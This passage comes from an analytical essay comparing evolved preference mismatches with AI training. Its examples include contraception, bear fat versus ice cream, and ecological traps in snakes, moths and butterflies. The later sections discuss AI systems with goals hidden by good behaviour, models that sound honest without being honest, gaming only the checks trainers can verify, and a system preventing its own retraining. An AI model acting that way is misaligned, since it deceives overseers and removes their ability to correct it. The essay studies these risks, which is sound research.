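If the drive is inherited, the argument from new options still holds. Selection supplied the drive (step 2), and no one could tell it from a desire for children by looking at the old choices (step 5). Someone able to examine the villagers' minds closely enough could have found it before the pill arrived. If Kaplan is right, the argument keeps its form but its example changes. The goal would then be status, and the options that separated it from reproduction would be long schooling and salaried work, with contraception as a convenient means.

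If individuals learned the preference, selection supplied only a way of learning. Step 5 then fails for this preference, because the old behaviour may have accurately shown what people wanted at the time. Studying people more closely would have revealed how they learn but not what they would later want, which also depended on experiences they had not yet had. Culture makes prediction even harder because each person learns from others whose preferences are also changing, so a forecaster would have to know how the whole population would develop.

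The analogy with AI in step 6 would then need a different warning. Step 6 concerns a goal that a system already has at the end of training but that its good behaviour hides. To the extent that people learned to want small families, that desire is an example of a goal acquired after training. Even a perfect inspection at the end of training would miss such a goal, because the system would not have it yet.

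## Could an observer of ancestral humans have predicted contraception?

Even if people learned to want small families, their interest in sex is largely inherited, and a careful observer might have foreseen what it would lead to. Suppose an alien scientist spends some years with foragers 50,000 years ago. A colleague then asks it to estimate the probability that most couples, given a safe and reliable contraceptive, would keep having sex and use the contraceptive to have fewer children than they could raise.

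This question is narrower than whether contraception was predictable. That might also mean predicting that people would invent the pill or that families would shrink to two children. Those outcomes depend on chemistry, schools, wages and neighbours, so the alien could hardly foresee them by studying foragers.

### What the alien knows

An observer who had watched only everyday life would have seen couples have sex, women give birth and parents feed their children. A desire for sex and a desire for children would both produce this behaviour, so the observer's forecast about contraception would be little better than a guess.

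Learning what natural selection favors may make the alien's forecast worse. An alien that mistakenly assumes people want what selection favors will predict that they refuse the contraceptive or use it only to space births. A more careful alien would reason, as Tooby and Cosmides do, that selection leaves animals with drives that promoted reproduction in the past. It could then rule out drives that would have left no descendants, such as a universal dislike of sex. But many combinations of drives would have led people to reproduce, and knowing what selection favors does little to help the alien work out which combination they have.

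Knowing the mechanism helps much more. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that people have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and that the brain produces pleasure from sex whether or not it can lead to a child. An alien that learned this by studying the human nervous system could predict with some confidence that people would still enjoy sex with a contraceptive. But couples also need a reason to use one, so the alien would have to know how they weigh another child against the work of raising it.

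An alien that was free to experiment could hand out the contraceptive and see who used it. Before it had a working one, it could describe the effect, offer a dummy pill and count how many people asked for more, which would show whether they wanted to avoid births. The results would hold for those people at that time, but might not hold for their grandchildren, who might have different customs. The alien could also test only the options it had thought of.

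### Putting numbers on the evidence

The alien can still improve its forecast without experiments by looking at the right behaviour. Suppose it starts by giving a probability of one third to each of three hypotheses. The first is that people want as many descendants as possible, the second is that they want sex and will care for any children who are born, and the third is that they want many children to bring up.

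The alien can learn from evidence by using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then scales the results to add up to 1. The likelihoods in this table are invented.

| Evidence | If people maximize descendants | If they want sex and care for children once born | If they want many children |
|---|---|---|---|
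| Couples have sex, women have many births, parents look after their children | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Couples also have sex when it cannot lead to a birth | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Births are far apart, and parents sometimes kill newborns in hard times | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Some couples who could raise another child use withdrawal or abortion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| *Probability after the first row* | 34% | 32% | 34% |
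| *Probability after all four rows* | 7% | 76% | 17% |

Everyday behaviour barely changes the alien's probabilities, but the other evidence changes them considerably. The four likelihoods in the middle column multiply to 0.2025, compared with 0.0192 in the left column and 0.0448 in the right. Dividing 0.2025 by the sum of the three products, 0.2665, gives the middle hypothesis a probability of 76%.

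To make a forecast, the alien must also estimate how likely each kind of person would be to use the contraceptive to limit their family. Suppose it estimates 5% for people who maximize descendants, 80% for people who want sex and care for children once born, and 10% for people who want many children. The 80% is high because parents who love their children know that another one means more work and less food for the rest. With these estimates, the forecast is 31% after the first row and 63% after all four.

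These figures depend heavily on the last row. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible might also end a pregnancy, to save food for the children already born. If the alien raised that likelihood from 0.10 to 0.40, its forecast would fall to 53%. Multiplying the rows also assumes the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. Abortion and infanticide may well happen for the same reasons. If so, the alien is partly counting the same evidence twice, and its forecast should move less.

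### Birth control before contraceptives

Nobody recorded what people did 50,000 years ago, so the evidence for the last three rows comes from later societies. The anthropologist George Devereux surveyed about 400 of them in *A Study of Abortion in Primitive Societies* (1955) and concluded that abortion is universal. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found reports of infanticide in most of a sample of 60 societies. Typically, the baby was deformed, was a twin, was born too soon after the last one or had no father to support it. Withdrawal appears in the Book of Genesis, where Onan uses it to avoid giving his dead brother an heir, but there is less evidence of it among foragers.

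The alien can learn little about human goals from wide birth spacing or infanticide. Among the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari, births were about four years apart, largely because frequent breastfeeding delays ovulation, so the spacing need not reflect anyone's choice. Nicholas Blurton Jones also calculated in 1986 that intervals of about this length left !Kung mothers with the most surviving children. Parents may also end up with more descendants if they kill a baby that would probably die anyway and so protect an older child. Wide spacing and infanticide are therefore about as likely if people maximize descendants as if they want sex and care for their children, so the table gives both hypotheses the same figure.

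Asking people might have misled the alien. Barry and Bonnie Hewlett's *Sex and Searching for Children among Aka Foragers and Ngandu Farmers of Central Africa* (2010) reports that married Aka couples had sex often and described it largely as work to get a child, although they also enjoyed it. An alien that took this at face value would think it more likely that people want many children, and it might well be right about the Aka.

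Abortion and withdrawal are the best evidence, because couples who use them, like couples who use contraception, have sex but try to avoid a birth. The simple comparison at the start of the argument included only two old options, sex and no sex, but ancestral humans also had these crude substitutes for contraception. Their behaviour therefore partly revealed their goals, though less clearly than it would today.

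### A cheap way to have many descendants

Many people use contraception, which reduces their number of descendants. Sperm donation can greatly increase a man's number of descendants and requires little of him, so whether men choose to donate tests the same hypotheses.

A man can have many more children by donating sperm. *Ethical sperm donation* quotes Schou, of the Danish sperm bank Cryos, as saying that its average donor will have 25 children and some will have more than 100. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* cites a study in which only 4% of applicants became donors, because the rest dropped out or failed the screening. If both figures apply to the same sperm bank, an application still leads to one child on average (4% of 25), and the donor doesn't have to raise it.

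Few men donate sperm. O'Reilly, Bowen and colleagues (*Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada*, 2017) put the number of unpaid Canadian donors at about 60, in a country with 4.3 million men aged 21 to 40, or about one donor per 72,000 of these men. In an Australian online survey by Whyte, Chan and colleagues (*Understanding the Reasons Why Men and Women Do Not Donate Gametes*, 2022), 6 of 352 men had ever donated.

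However, the number of donors understates men's interest. Canada bans payment and screens donors strictly, and O'Reilly and colleagues cite a clinic where only one of 78 men who came forward was eligible. Many men may not know that donors are needed. Clinics also see only some of those who want to donate. Freeman, Jadva and colleagues (2016) note in *Online sperm donation* that substantially more donors register on websites that connect them with recipients. In *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?*, an Austrian survey of students, 39% of the men were potential donors, and they cared more about passing on their genes than doubtful donors did.

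However, O'Reilly and colleagues cite research in which only one in 20 people who said they were willing to donate actually did. Men who do donate often have other reasons. According to *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, researchers have often found that the main ones are money, curiosity about sperm quality and altruism.

People's reasons for not donating are more revealing than the numbers. Some in Whyte and colleagues' survey had never considered it. A 34-year-old man wanted to know how many children he would leave in the world, and a 48-year-old man worried about having to pay child support. A 26-year-old woman did not want other couples to have children from her eggs because she would feel she should be their parent too. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would have looked into donation and would welcome strangers who offered to raise the children. *Some humans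 are fitness maximizers* suggests that a man with this goal would donate as often as he could, perhaps under a dozen false identities.

Pinker writes in *Discover* that nobody strives to spread their genes, with rare exceptions such as a fertility doctor who secretly inseminated patients with his own semen and the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether you would agree to die if something used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible, and whether you would stop loving your children if they no longer had genomes. Most people would presumably answer no to both.

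So the hypothesis that people maximize descendants fits the evidence poorly. But sperm donation does little to distinguish the other two hypotheses, because a man who wants many children to bring up gains nothing from children he will never meet. The alien also could not have used this evidence, because ancestral humans had no sperm banks.

### Honey, salt and bear fat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a different alien to argue that even a good knowledge of our history would not have been enough to predict what we want. Their alien knows that selection shaped human taste to favour energy-rich food, so it expects people to like fat and sugar, and perhaps salt if it has studied evolution closely. It therefore predicts that people will want bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but people fill their supermarkets with ice cream instead. Yudkowsky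 and Soares conclude that we likewise could not predict what an AI system will want from knowing how it was trained.

*I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes a blogger's attempt at the alien's recipe. In November 2025 the blogger served rendered bear fat with honey and salt, on bread and crackers, at a gathering of bloggers, and gave it 6 or 7 out of 10. About ten other people came, and six filled in a survey rating both bear fat and ice cream. Each food averaged 8.5. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one rated them equally.

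This is very weak evidence that people in general like the two foods equally. The tasters had chosen to try bear fat and may have enjoyed the novelty. They compared their memory of ice cream to a snack made with expensive honey and salt. The fat was also rendered, whereas Yudkowsky originally wrote about raw bear fat. But the tasting shows that the alien's dish, which is supposed to sound absurd, can be pleasant to eat.

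Yudkowsky replied that the dish is not popular in supermarkets, and guessed that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong or had never liked ice cream much. He asked why nobody was betting that it would sell if a third of those who try it prefer it to ice cream. The blogger answered that bears are wild animals, and that even a food truck would struggle to find a steady supply of their fat. Other readers argued that farmers can produce cream and plant sugar cheaply, and that people digest cream more easily than large amounts of pure fat.

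The supply objection is strong because what people buy depends on prices as well as tastes. The absence of bear fat from shops does not show that people would dislike it. If the alien was predicting what shops would sell, its forecast was still wrong, but the mistake was about farming. To avoid it, the alien would have needed to study cows and bears more closely, not human desires.

The analogy is supposed to show that an agent becomes harder to predict as it gains power. One reader also pointed out that if people really preferred bear fat and ate ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, greater power over nature would bring them closer to the alien's forecast. The reader still expected the analogy to work in the end, because people who could design any food and alter their taste buds would probably choose something much stranger than bear fat or ice cream.

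### The kind of thing and the exact thing

The alien correctly predicted the kind of food people like but not the particular food they would eat most, partly because it assumed that more sugar and fat is always better. An equal mix of honey and animal fat has more than twice as much sugar and fat as ice cream, but an appetite can peak below the maximum, as gull chicks' responses to thin rods did. If the alien could have experimented, it would have avoided this error by offering people both foods.

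The alien's failure to predict ice cream may not matter, because predicting the kind of thing people will choose is enough when everything of that kind has much the same effect on what the forecaster cares about. The forecast that people will eat a lot of sweet, sticky food is enough for a dentist who wants to know whether they will damage their teeth, but not for a sugar farmer, who would go out of business if they switched to sucralose.

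If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people who worry about AI are more like the farmer than the dentist. Suppose engineers can predict that a system will want something like human approval. Real people could give that approval, but perhaps so could something that merely resembles them, and the difference would matter enormously to us. Still, the fact that nobody knows which version the system will want doesn't show that it is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that most versions would be bad for people, or that a powerful system would seek out the bad ones.

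Soares tries to support this claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He separates the modest point that people do not maximize fitness from the stronger one that if an AI system cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness, a future it shaped would not be good. He defends the stronger point by arguing that the best way to satisfy a goal is often extreme, and that goals that look alike in ordinary conditions can differ greatly at the extremes. He also describes the usual reply that an AI system surrounded by other intelligent beings would face pressures like those that made people fair and cooperative. He considers this wishful thinking but defers the argument. None of this follows from the ice cream case, in which the alien's failure to name the dessert harmed nobody.

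Forecasts that identify only the kind of outcome can also be useful in practice. Lieder, in his comments on Hanson's essay, proposed that engineers could use them to list the ways a particular training set is likely to go wrong, and then prevent those failures or keep the system away from situations that would cause them. He compared this to banning highly addictive drugs that mimic the brain's own signals. Grunewald accepted that such reasoning might show that failures are very likely, but doubted that this would help engineers much if they could not say which failures to expect. Both positions depend on how long the list of possible failures is, and the human examples provide little evidence about that.

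The worked example does support the more modest warning that good behaviour can hide a goal. Everyday behaviour left all three hypotheses open, and the alien could tell them apart only later.

### Knowing how the story ends

Everyone who makes these judgements already knows about condoms and ice cream, so the judgements are all open to hindsight bias. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

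Hindsight probably makes contraception look easier to predict than it was. Whoever fills in the likelihoods in the alien's table already knows that abortion and withdrawal point towards the right answer, and so picks them out from everything else foragers do. A real alien would also have seen rituals, feuds and body paint, and would not have known which behaviours mattered. The explanation that cream is easier to digest than pure fat has the same problem. The reader who proposed it admitted thinking of it only after learning what eating a lot of pure fat feels like.

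But hindsight can also make things look harder to predict than they were. Yudkowsky knew that people eat ice cream when he made up the alien's forecast, so he could choose a wrong answer that sounded ridiculous. A serious alien forecaster might have said "something cold, sweet and creamy", or "many foods with fat and sugar, made from whatever animals they learn to farm". The example does not show how well a serious forecaster would do, because no forecaster took part.

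A fair test would specify what the forecaster knows and record the forecast before anyone learns the outcome. Redish's prediction that cocaine would not show blocking met this standard, and it was wrong. Another reader of the bear fat post asked for a similar test, in which the forecaster would predict a feature of the evolved world that they did not already know. The reader who had explained the success of cream declined, arguing that nobody needs to forecast ice cream from the Stone Age. Thousands of years passed between the first livestock and the first ice cream, and an observer who kept watching could have improved the forecast during that time.

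## How populations escape ecological traps, and what that says about correcting goals

When nobody foresees how animals will respond to a new option, it may still be possible to correct the response after the harm appears. There are four ways out of an ecological trap:

1. **Selection on the preference.** Animals that choose the harmful option leave fewer young, so an inherited preference for it becomes rarer.
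2. **Learning.** An animal discovers the harm and chooses differently next time.
3. **Restoring the cue's meaning.** People change the environment so that the cue again goes with a good outcome.
4. **Removing the option.** People close the hayfield or clear away the beer bottles.

Selection and learning change the animals, while restoring a cue or removing an option changes only their surroundings, so the old preference can cause harm again if the surroundings change back. But changing the surroundings can be much quicker. The Large Blue butterfly died out in Britain after a disease killed many of the rabbits that grazed its habitat and the plants grew taller, cooling the ground. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) reports that conservationists could bring the butterfly back only after they had restored the grazing. They did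 not have to change the butterflies' preferences.

### What evolved escape requires

Selection can remove a harmful preference only if animals differ in it, if they inherit some of the difference, and if enough of them survive for long enough. Biologists estimate the speed of the change with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is the average of a trait among the animals that breed minus the average in the whole population. Heritability is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on to their young, on a scale from 0 to 1. The response is how far the average moves in one generation.

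Suppose poisonous toads reach a population of 1,000 snakes. On average, a snake has a 50% chance of eating a toad and dying before it breeds, but this chance varies among snakes with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Among the half that survive, the average chance was 42%, because snakes that were more likely to eat toads died more often. The selection differential, which is the survivors' average minus the original average, is −8 points. If heritability is 0.5, the next generation's average falls by 4 points to 46%. If heritability is 0.1, it falls by only 0.8 points.

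Meanwhile, if each survivor leaves 1.6 young, the population falls by a fifth in the first generation and keeps shrinking until the average chance of eating a toad drops below 37.5%.

| Heritability | Average chance after one generation | Lowest number of snakes | When numbers start to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | About 620 | After 4 generations |
| 0.1 | 49.2% | About 150 | After 18 generations |
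| 0 | 50% | None (about 12 are left after 20 generations) | Never |

This calculation is optimistic because it keeps the variation constant. Selection uses variation up, and small populations lose more of it by chance. A population that starts with 100 snakes and a heritability of 0.1 would fall to about 15, and one bad winter could kill the rest.

Biologists call an escape of this kind evolutionary rescue. Pelletier and Coltman (2018), in *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?*, cite laboratory experiments in which large populations of yeast took about 25 generations to achieve it. That many generations would take 75 years for a snake that breeds at age three, and more than 700 years for people. Pelletier and Coltman also describe a population of Glanville fritillary butterflies in a landscape that people had broken into small patches. Selection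 favoured butterflies that were good at colonizing new patches, but this adaptation did not make up for the deaths, and the population went extinct.

Even weak selection can make a population adapt quickly if the trait under selection is highly heritable. Phillips (2004) estimated that cane toads exert only weak selection on the keelback, an Australian snake, but that the snake's resistance to toad poison is highly heritable, and concluded that the keelback could adapt quickly.

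### Snakes that leave toads alone

Australia had no native toads when people introduced the cane toad in 1935. The red-bellied black snake eats mainly frogs and has little resistance to the toad's poison. A snake that eats a large toad will probably die.

In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) caught 12 black snakes in areas where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and 12 in areas without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad, three days apart, with the toad's main poison glands cut out so that the snake would survive. All 24 ate the frog. Six of the 12 snakes from toad-free areas also ate the toad, but none from toad areas did. In a separate test, a dose of toad poison slowed the swimming of snakes from toad areas less than that of other snakes, and the longer toads had lived in an area, the more resistant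 its snakes were.

The snakes from toad areas might have learned to avoid toads. To test this, Phillips and Shine gave 16 snakes from toad-free areas an unfamiliar lizard or a laboratory mouse laced with poison, at 65% of the dose that would kill half of them. That dose slows a snake by more than half for over a day, but the snakes later accepted the same prey as readily as before. Repeated small doses didn't make snakes more resistant either. They conclude that the snakes from toad areas had evolved in fewer than 23 generations.

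The black snake study leaves open what evolved. Snakes in toad areas may be born with an aversion to toads, or they may have evolved the ability to learn from a single bad meal. Garter snakes in North America, which often live alongside poisonous newts, can learn this way. Nobody had measured how heritable the black snake's choice of prey is, and toads might have some feature that helps snakes learn and that a poisoned mouse would lack.

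The black snakes also changed in a way that need not involve preference. Phillips and Shine (2004), in *Adapting to an invasive species*, reported that black snakes' heads had become smaller for their body size since the toads arrived. This makes the snakes less able to swallow a toad big enough to kill them, even if they still want to eat it. The toads also become smaller and less poisonous the longer they have lived in an area.

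Some other predators have fared worse. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, surveyed 45 sites and found that one species of large monitor lizard collapsed when toads arrived. It had not recovered at most sites, although toads had been at some sites for up to 80 years. A second species was largely unaffected, possibly because it had more alternative food. So a species that does well after a new danger arrives may not have corrected anything.

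### Moths that fly less to lamps

Lamps attract moths and often kill them, so in cities selection should favour moths that respond to light less. Altermatt and Ebert tested this in *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution* (2016). They collected young caterpillars of the spindle ermine moth from brightly lit towns and from dark countryside, reared them under the same conditions, and released the adults at one end of a large cage with a light trap at the other. The town moths had a 30% weaker tendency to fly to the light.

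Town moths may reach lamps less often because they fly less, rather than because lamps attract them less. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, measured 680 of the same moths, which had been frozen since the experiment. The town moths had slightly smaller wings, by about 4% in males, and females with smaller wings were less likely to have reached the light. If town moths do fly less, they may also be worse at finding food and colonizing new places.

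The evidence for evolution is not complete either. The caterpillars hatched in the wild, so their mothers' condition or their own first days could have affected them. Breeding the moths in captivity for two generations would help settle this.

An experimenter can't tell from a light-trap count whether town moths are less attracted to light or are weaker fliers. The experimenter would need to test whether the moths also fly less in the dark or towards a mate.

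### A preference that would not move

Spider mites are tiny pests that feed on many plants. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, tried to change which plant they choose. In each round, they put 100 females from each population between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf and waited 24 hours. They let only the mites on tomato breed in four populations, only those on cucumber in four others, and alternated between the two in the last four. Selection was very strong, since a mite that made the wrong choice left no offspring in the experiment.

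The mites lived on tomato between the tests, but after ten generations none of the groups had changed its choice, and the mites still tended to prefer cucumber. At the start they reproduced about equally well on both plants, but by the end they did better on tomato. Because their bodies had changed, their old preference for cucumber had become a trap.

Mortier and Bonte think the mites probably lacked inherited variation in the preference, because each generation had few parents and earlier selection might already have removed the alternatives. They did not measure this variation, but under the breeder's equation, a trait with zero heritability does not respond to selection, however strong the selection is.

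They also explain why some traps fade more easily than others. If animals are born preferring a particular plant, a trap can last a long time. If they prefer whatever plant they grew up on, a few will end up on the better plant by accident. Their young will grow up there, prefer it and leave more offspring, so the trap should gradually disappear. The mites seemed to have both kinds of preference, since those raised on cucumber chose cucumber more often than those raised on tomato did.

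### A meadow where adapting was the danger

The Edith's checkerspot butterflies in Schneider's Meadow, Nevada, had plenty of inherited variation, which helped destroy them. They traditionally laid their eggs on *Collinsia*, a small native plant that often withers before the caterpillars have finished feeding. Cattle ranching brought in a European plantain that stays green longer. In 1982, 24% of the young on plantain survived from egg to the second caterpillar stage, compared with 4% on *Collinsia*.

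The females' preference had a heritability of about 0.9 and changed fast. About 7% of the females tested in 1982 preferred plantain. By 1990 about half did, and in 2005 and 2007 all of them did. Butterflies raised in the laboratory showed the same trend, so the change was at least partly inherited. *Collinsia* still grew around the meadow, but the butterflies had stopped using it.

In late 2005 the meadow changed hands and the cattle left. By March 2007 grass surrounded 96% of the plantains, up from less than 10%. Later measurements suggest that the grass cooled the egg sites by more than 7°C, which is bad for an insect that needs warmth. From 2008 to 2012 researchers found no butterflies. Singer and Parmesan attribute the extinction to the cooling, mainly because other butterflies have declined in the same way, but did not test this by experiment.

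By 2008 the grass had thinned, and fewer than a fifth of the plantains were still surrounded by it. Most of the *Collinsia* had stayed in the open, so a population that still used both plants would probably have survived. In 2014 researchers found nine webs of caterpillars in the meadow, all on *Collinsia*, the offspring of butterflies that had arrived from elsewhere.

Singer and Parmesan point out that this case does not fit the published definitions of a trap, because plantain was the better plant while the butterflies were adapting to it. Plantain may even have saved them once, since the survivors of a severe frost in 1988 lived in a small area without *Collinsia*. *A poison'd chalice tale* lists the switch to plantain as one of six diet changes that researchers saw in different populations of the species over 50 years.

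Selection can therefore correct a preference so thoroughly for present conditions that the old preference is gone when conditions change again. The butterflies evolved a preference that suited a meadow with cattle, and selection doesn't preserve an old preference in case it is needed later.

### When learning helps

Learning can be much faster than selection, but an animal can learn from a mistake only if it survives, connects the harm with its choice and gets to choose again. A black snake that eats a large toad usually dies. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road does not see them die, and has no second batch to lay elsewhere. Such animals can learn only if they first meet a milder version of the danger, such as a toad too small to kill a snake.

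Red-necked grebes, which are long-lived water birds, meet all three conditions. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, followed grebes on Polish fish ponds, some of which held year-old carp. In spring, the smaller carp were good food for the adults. But by the time the chicks hatched, the carp were too big for them to eat and had eaten or driven out much of the chicks' other prey, and many broods starved.

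Grebe pairs left bad ponds in 33 of 40 cases, but left good ponds in only 12 of 53. Of the 33 pairs that moved, 25 chose a pond that had been good the year before. But the fish farmers often changed the stock between years, so last year's good pond could be this year's bad one. The birds had learned from their failure, but their way of choosing a new pond works only if ponds stay the same.

Animals can also learn too broad a lesson. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, found that Australian rainbowfish learned to avoid cane toad tadpoles after repeated encounters. Fish from a population that had never lived with toads became wary of tadpoles in general. Fish that already lived with toads attacked fewer native tadpoles too, so they passed up good food.

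### Is selection raising human fertility?

If small families reduce people's fitness, as the Swedish records suggest, selection should favour inherited traits that lead people to have more children. The breeder's equation roughly estimates how fast this could happen.

Suppose people have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. People with more children contribute more to the next generation, so we count each parent once for every child. Counted this way, the average parent has 2.5 children, one more than the population average, and this difference is the selection differential. Estimates of the heritability of fertility from twins and DNA vary with the method, country and generation, but many lie between about 0.1 and 0.4. At 0.1, fertility would rise by 0.1 children per generation and take about six generations, or 180 years, to get from 1.5 to the replacement level of 2.1. At 0.3,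 it would take two generations.

These figures assume that nothing else changes. Since 1950, world fertility has fallen by about one child per woman in each generation, about ten times as fast as selection would raise it at a heritability of 0.1. Selection may well be raising fertility while schools, wages and customs lower it by more.

A heritability of 0.2 for fertility means that inherited differences account for a fifth of the variation in fertility among people in one population at one time. It doesn't mean that genes caused a fifth of the decline in fertility. Heritability can also change with circumstances. An inherited fondness for babies may have made little difference to family size when nearly everyone married young and had little control over births, but it could matter more with reliable contraception.

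Families pass on customs as well as genes. The Amish and similar communities could become a larger share of the population because they have many children, most of whom keep the customs. How much their share grows depends on how many people leave, which is no easier to predict than other cultural change.

Even a complete recovery in fertility would not give people the goal of spreading their genes. Selection would favour anything that leads to more births, which might be a stronger wish for children, an attraction to strict religious communities or carelessness with contraception. Each of these is only another proxy for inclusive fitness, and a later option could separate it from reproduction again.

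### Retraining an AI system after an error

Suppose an AI system behaves badly when it gets a new option, and its developers retrain it by rewarding better behaviour in similar situations. The animal cases suggest what this retraining needs in order to work.

Selection works even when nobody notices the error, because a dead snake can't breed. Developers, however, can correct only errors that they see or that lower the system's score. If the system does harm that nobody detects, retraining may leave the cause in place or even reward it.

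Rewards alone also can't strengthen a better behavior if the system never tries it, a problem similar to the one with the spider mites. Developers have an advantage because they can show the system examples of the behavior they want instead of waiting for it to find it by chance.

People also have to survive the error and still be able to correct it. Many black snakes died before the population escaped its trap, and it escaped because some snakes had never wanted to eat toads. Copies of one AI model don't vary like this, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. But developers lose little if a copy is lost, and they can save earlier versions and train them differently, whereas the butterflies could not go back to the preferences they had in 1982. A saved version does not undo harm in the world, though, and it is no use if the system has already prevented its developers from retraining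 it. The snake and butterfly cases don't show how likely such an error is.

A successful correction may also be narrower than it looks. Phillips and Shine compared toads with frogs, so we can't tell from their test whether snakes from toad areas would refuse other poisonous animals. Similarly, a system that developers have penalized for cheating on one test may have learned only to behave well on similar tests. To find out, they would have to give it quite different-looking chances to cheat. They should also check whether the system now refuses harmless requests, which would be the rainbowfish's mistake, and whether it misbehaves less only because it has become less capable, as may have happened with the town moths.

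The parallel is weakest on foresight, which selection lacks. Developers can invent options a system has never met and test it on them where mistakes do little damage, before anyone relies on it. But foresight is not enough without control over what happens next. In 1993 Singer, Parmesan and a colleague warned that the checkerspots might come to depend on how people used the meadow, and that people could change their habits faster than the butterflies could evolve. They were right, but they didn't own the meadow and couldn't control its use. Developers at least decide how to train their own systems and when to release them.

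## Where natural selection and AI training differ

Developers control how they train an AI system, whereas nobody controlled how natural selection shaped people. This and several other differences bear on step 6 of the argument from new options, which treats the two processes as alike. A difference matters here only if it involves something that helped cause the mismatch. With contraception, the mismatch arose partly because selection could shape brains only through genes, it could not give people a goal they had no concept of, and nothing corrected people when they began to use contraceptives. AI training differs on all these points, but writers disagree about whether that makes it safer.

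### A genome and a network's parameters

A neural network turns an input into an output using its parameters, numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Developers train a language model on text by gradient descent, which repeats three steps:

1. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next piece of it.
2. A program calculates, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the predictions.
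3. The program moves all the parameters a little in the better direction.

Later training rewards the model for good answers and again adjusts its parameters directly. Natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, by changing how common different genes are. The genes guide the growth of a brain, which then learns from experience.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare how much information natural selection and AI training can store. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four kinds, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the language models they use as an example, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

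Yudkowsky and Soares also say that selection could add only a handful of bits of information to the genome per generation. If each couple has eight children and two survive to breed, selection picks one child in four, which conveys two bits. At that rate, with a new generation every 20 years, selection would have added about 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, in the last million years. The true figure may be higher, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes and lets selection act on many of them at once. Even so, gradient descent can add far more information to a model from a thousand batches of text than selection adds to genes in a thousand generations.

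Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that because gradient descent is more precise than natural selection, it makes AI systems less like people. Their example is honesty. Our ancestors gained from looking like honest friends, but a few genes could not hold a full guide to when a lie would succeed. It was simpler to make people look honest by making them care about honesty and friendship. A neural network has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound honest in each situation without caring about honesty. They accept that gradient descent also favours simple solutions, but think it does so much less strongly.

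This account of honesty is a conjecture, and its proponents admit that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved. A small genome is evidently not enough to make an animal kind, since lions have one too and routinely kill other lions' cubs. Whether the difference in capacity helps or hurts developers also depends on what they can check. When they catch a model's lies, gradient descent can weaken the patterns that produced them, which natural selection couldn't do for any one person. When they can't catch the lies, a model with room for many patterns may learn which ones succeed.

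A model might also have no goal to hide. Llama has 126 layers, each with about four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before producing the next piece of text. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" was that such models were enormous collections of fairly shallow memorized patterns. Such a system would be more like a goose rolling an egg than a couple choosing a contraceptive. But they were describing the models of 2024, and by August 2025 they thought newer ones seemed less shallow. Models that write out their reasoning can also take many more steps.

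### Concepts that come before goals

Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that language models learn human concepts before later training shapes their behavior. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of human writing, which requires it to learn what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that the model's motives will be built around those concepts. By contrast, our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness when natural selection shaped their motives. He adds that researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognize, though he warns that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects.

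Carlsmith accepts that an agent can have a concept without being motivated by it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Likewise, a model can predict how a loyal friend would talk without being loyal to anyone.

People are an example of this too, since they have known about inclusive fitness for decades and almost nobody has adopted it as an aim. But people learn about it after their drives are in place, whereas a model learns what honesty is before its developers train it to be honest. The concept of a child may be a better comparison. Our ancestors could think about children, and many people want children and love them for their own sake. So when people had a concept close to what selection favored, selection seems to have made some use of it, although sexual desire still drove much of human reproduction.

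A model that has the intended concept will also have similar ones. Suppose trainers reward honest answers but can check only some of them. A model that understands honesty probably also understands what its trainers will judge to be honest. Either goal would earn the same reward on the questions the trainers can check, so the identification problem remains. The model is still better placed than our ancestors were, because it could at least acquire honesty as a goal, whereas they could not have acquired the goal of inclusive fitness.

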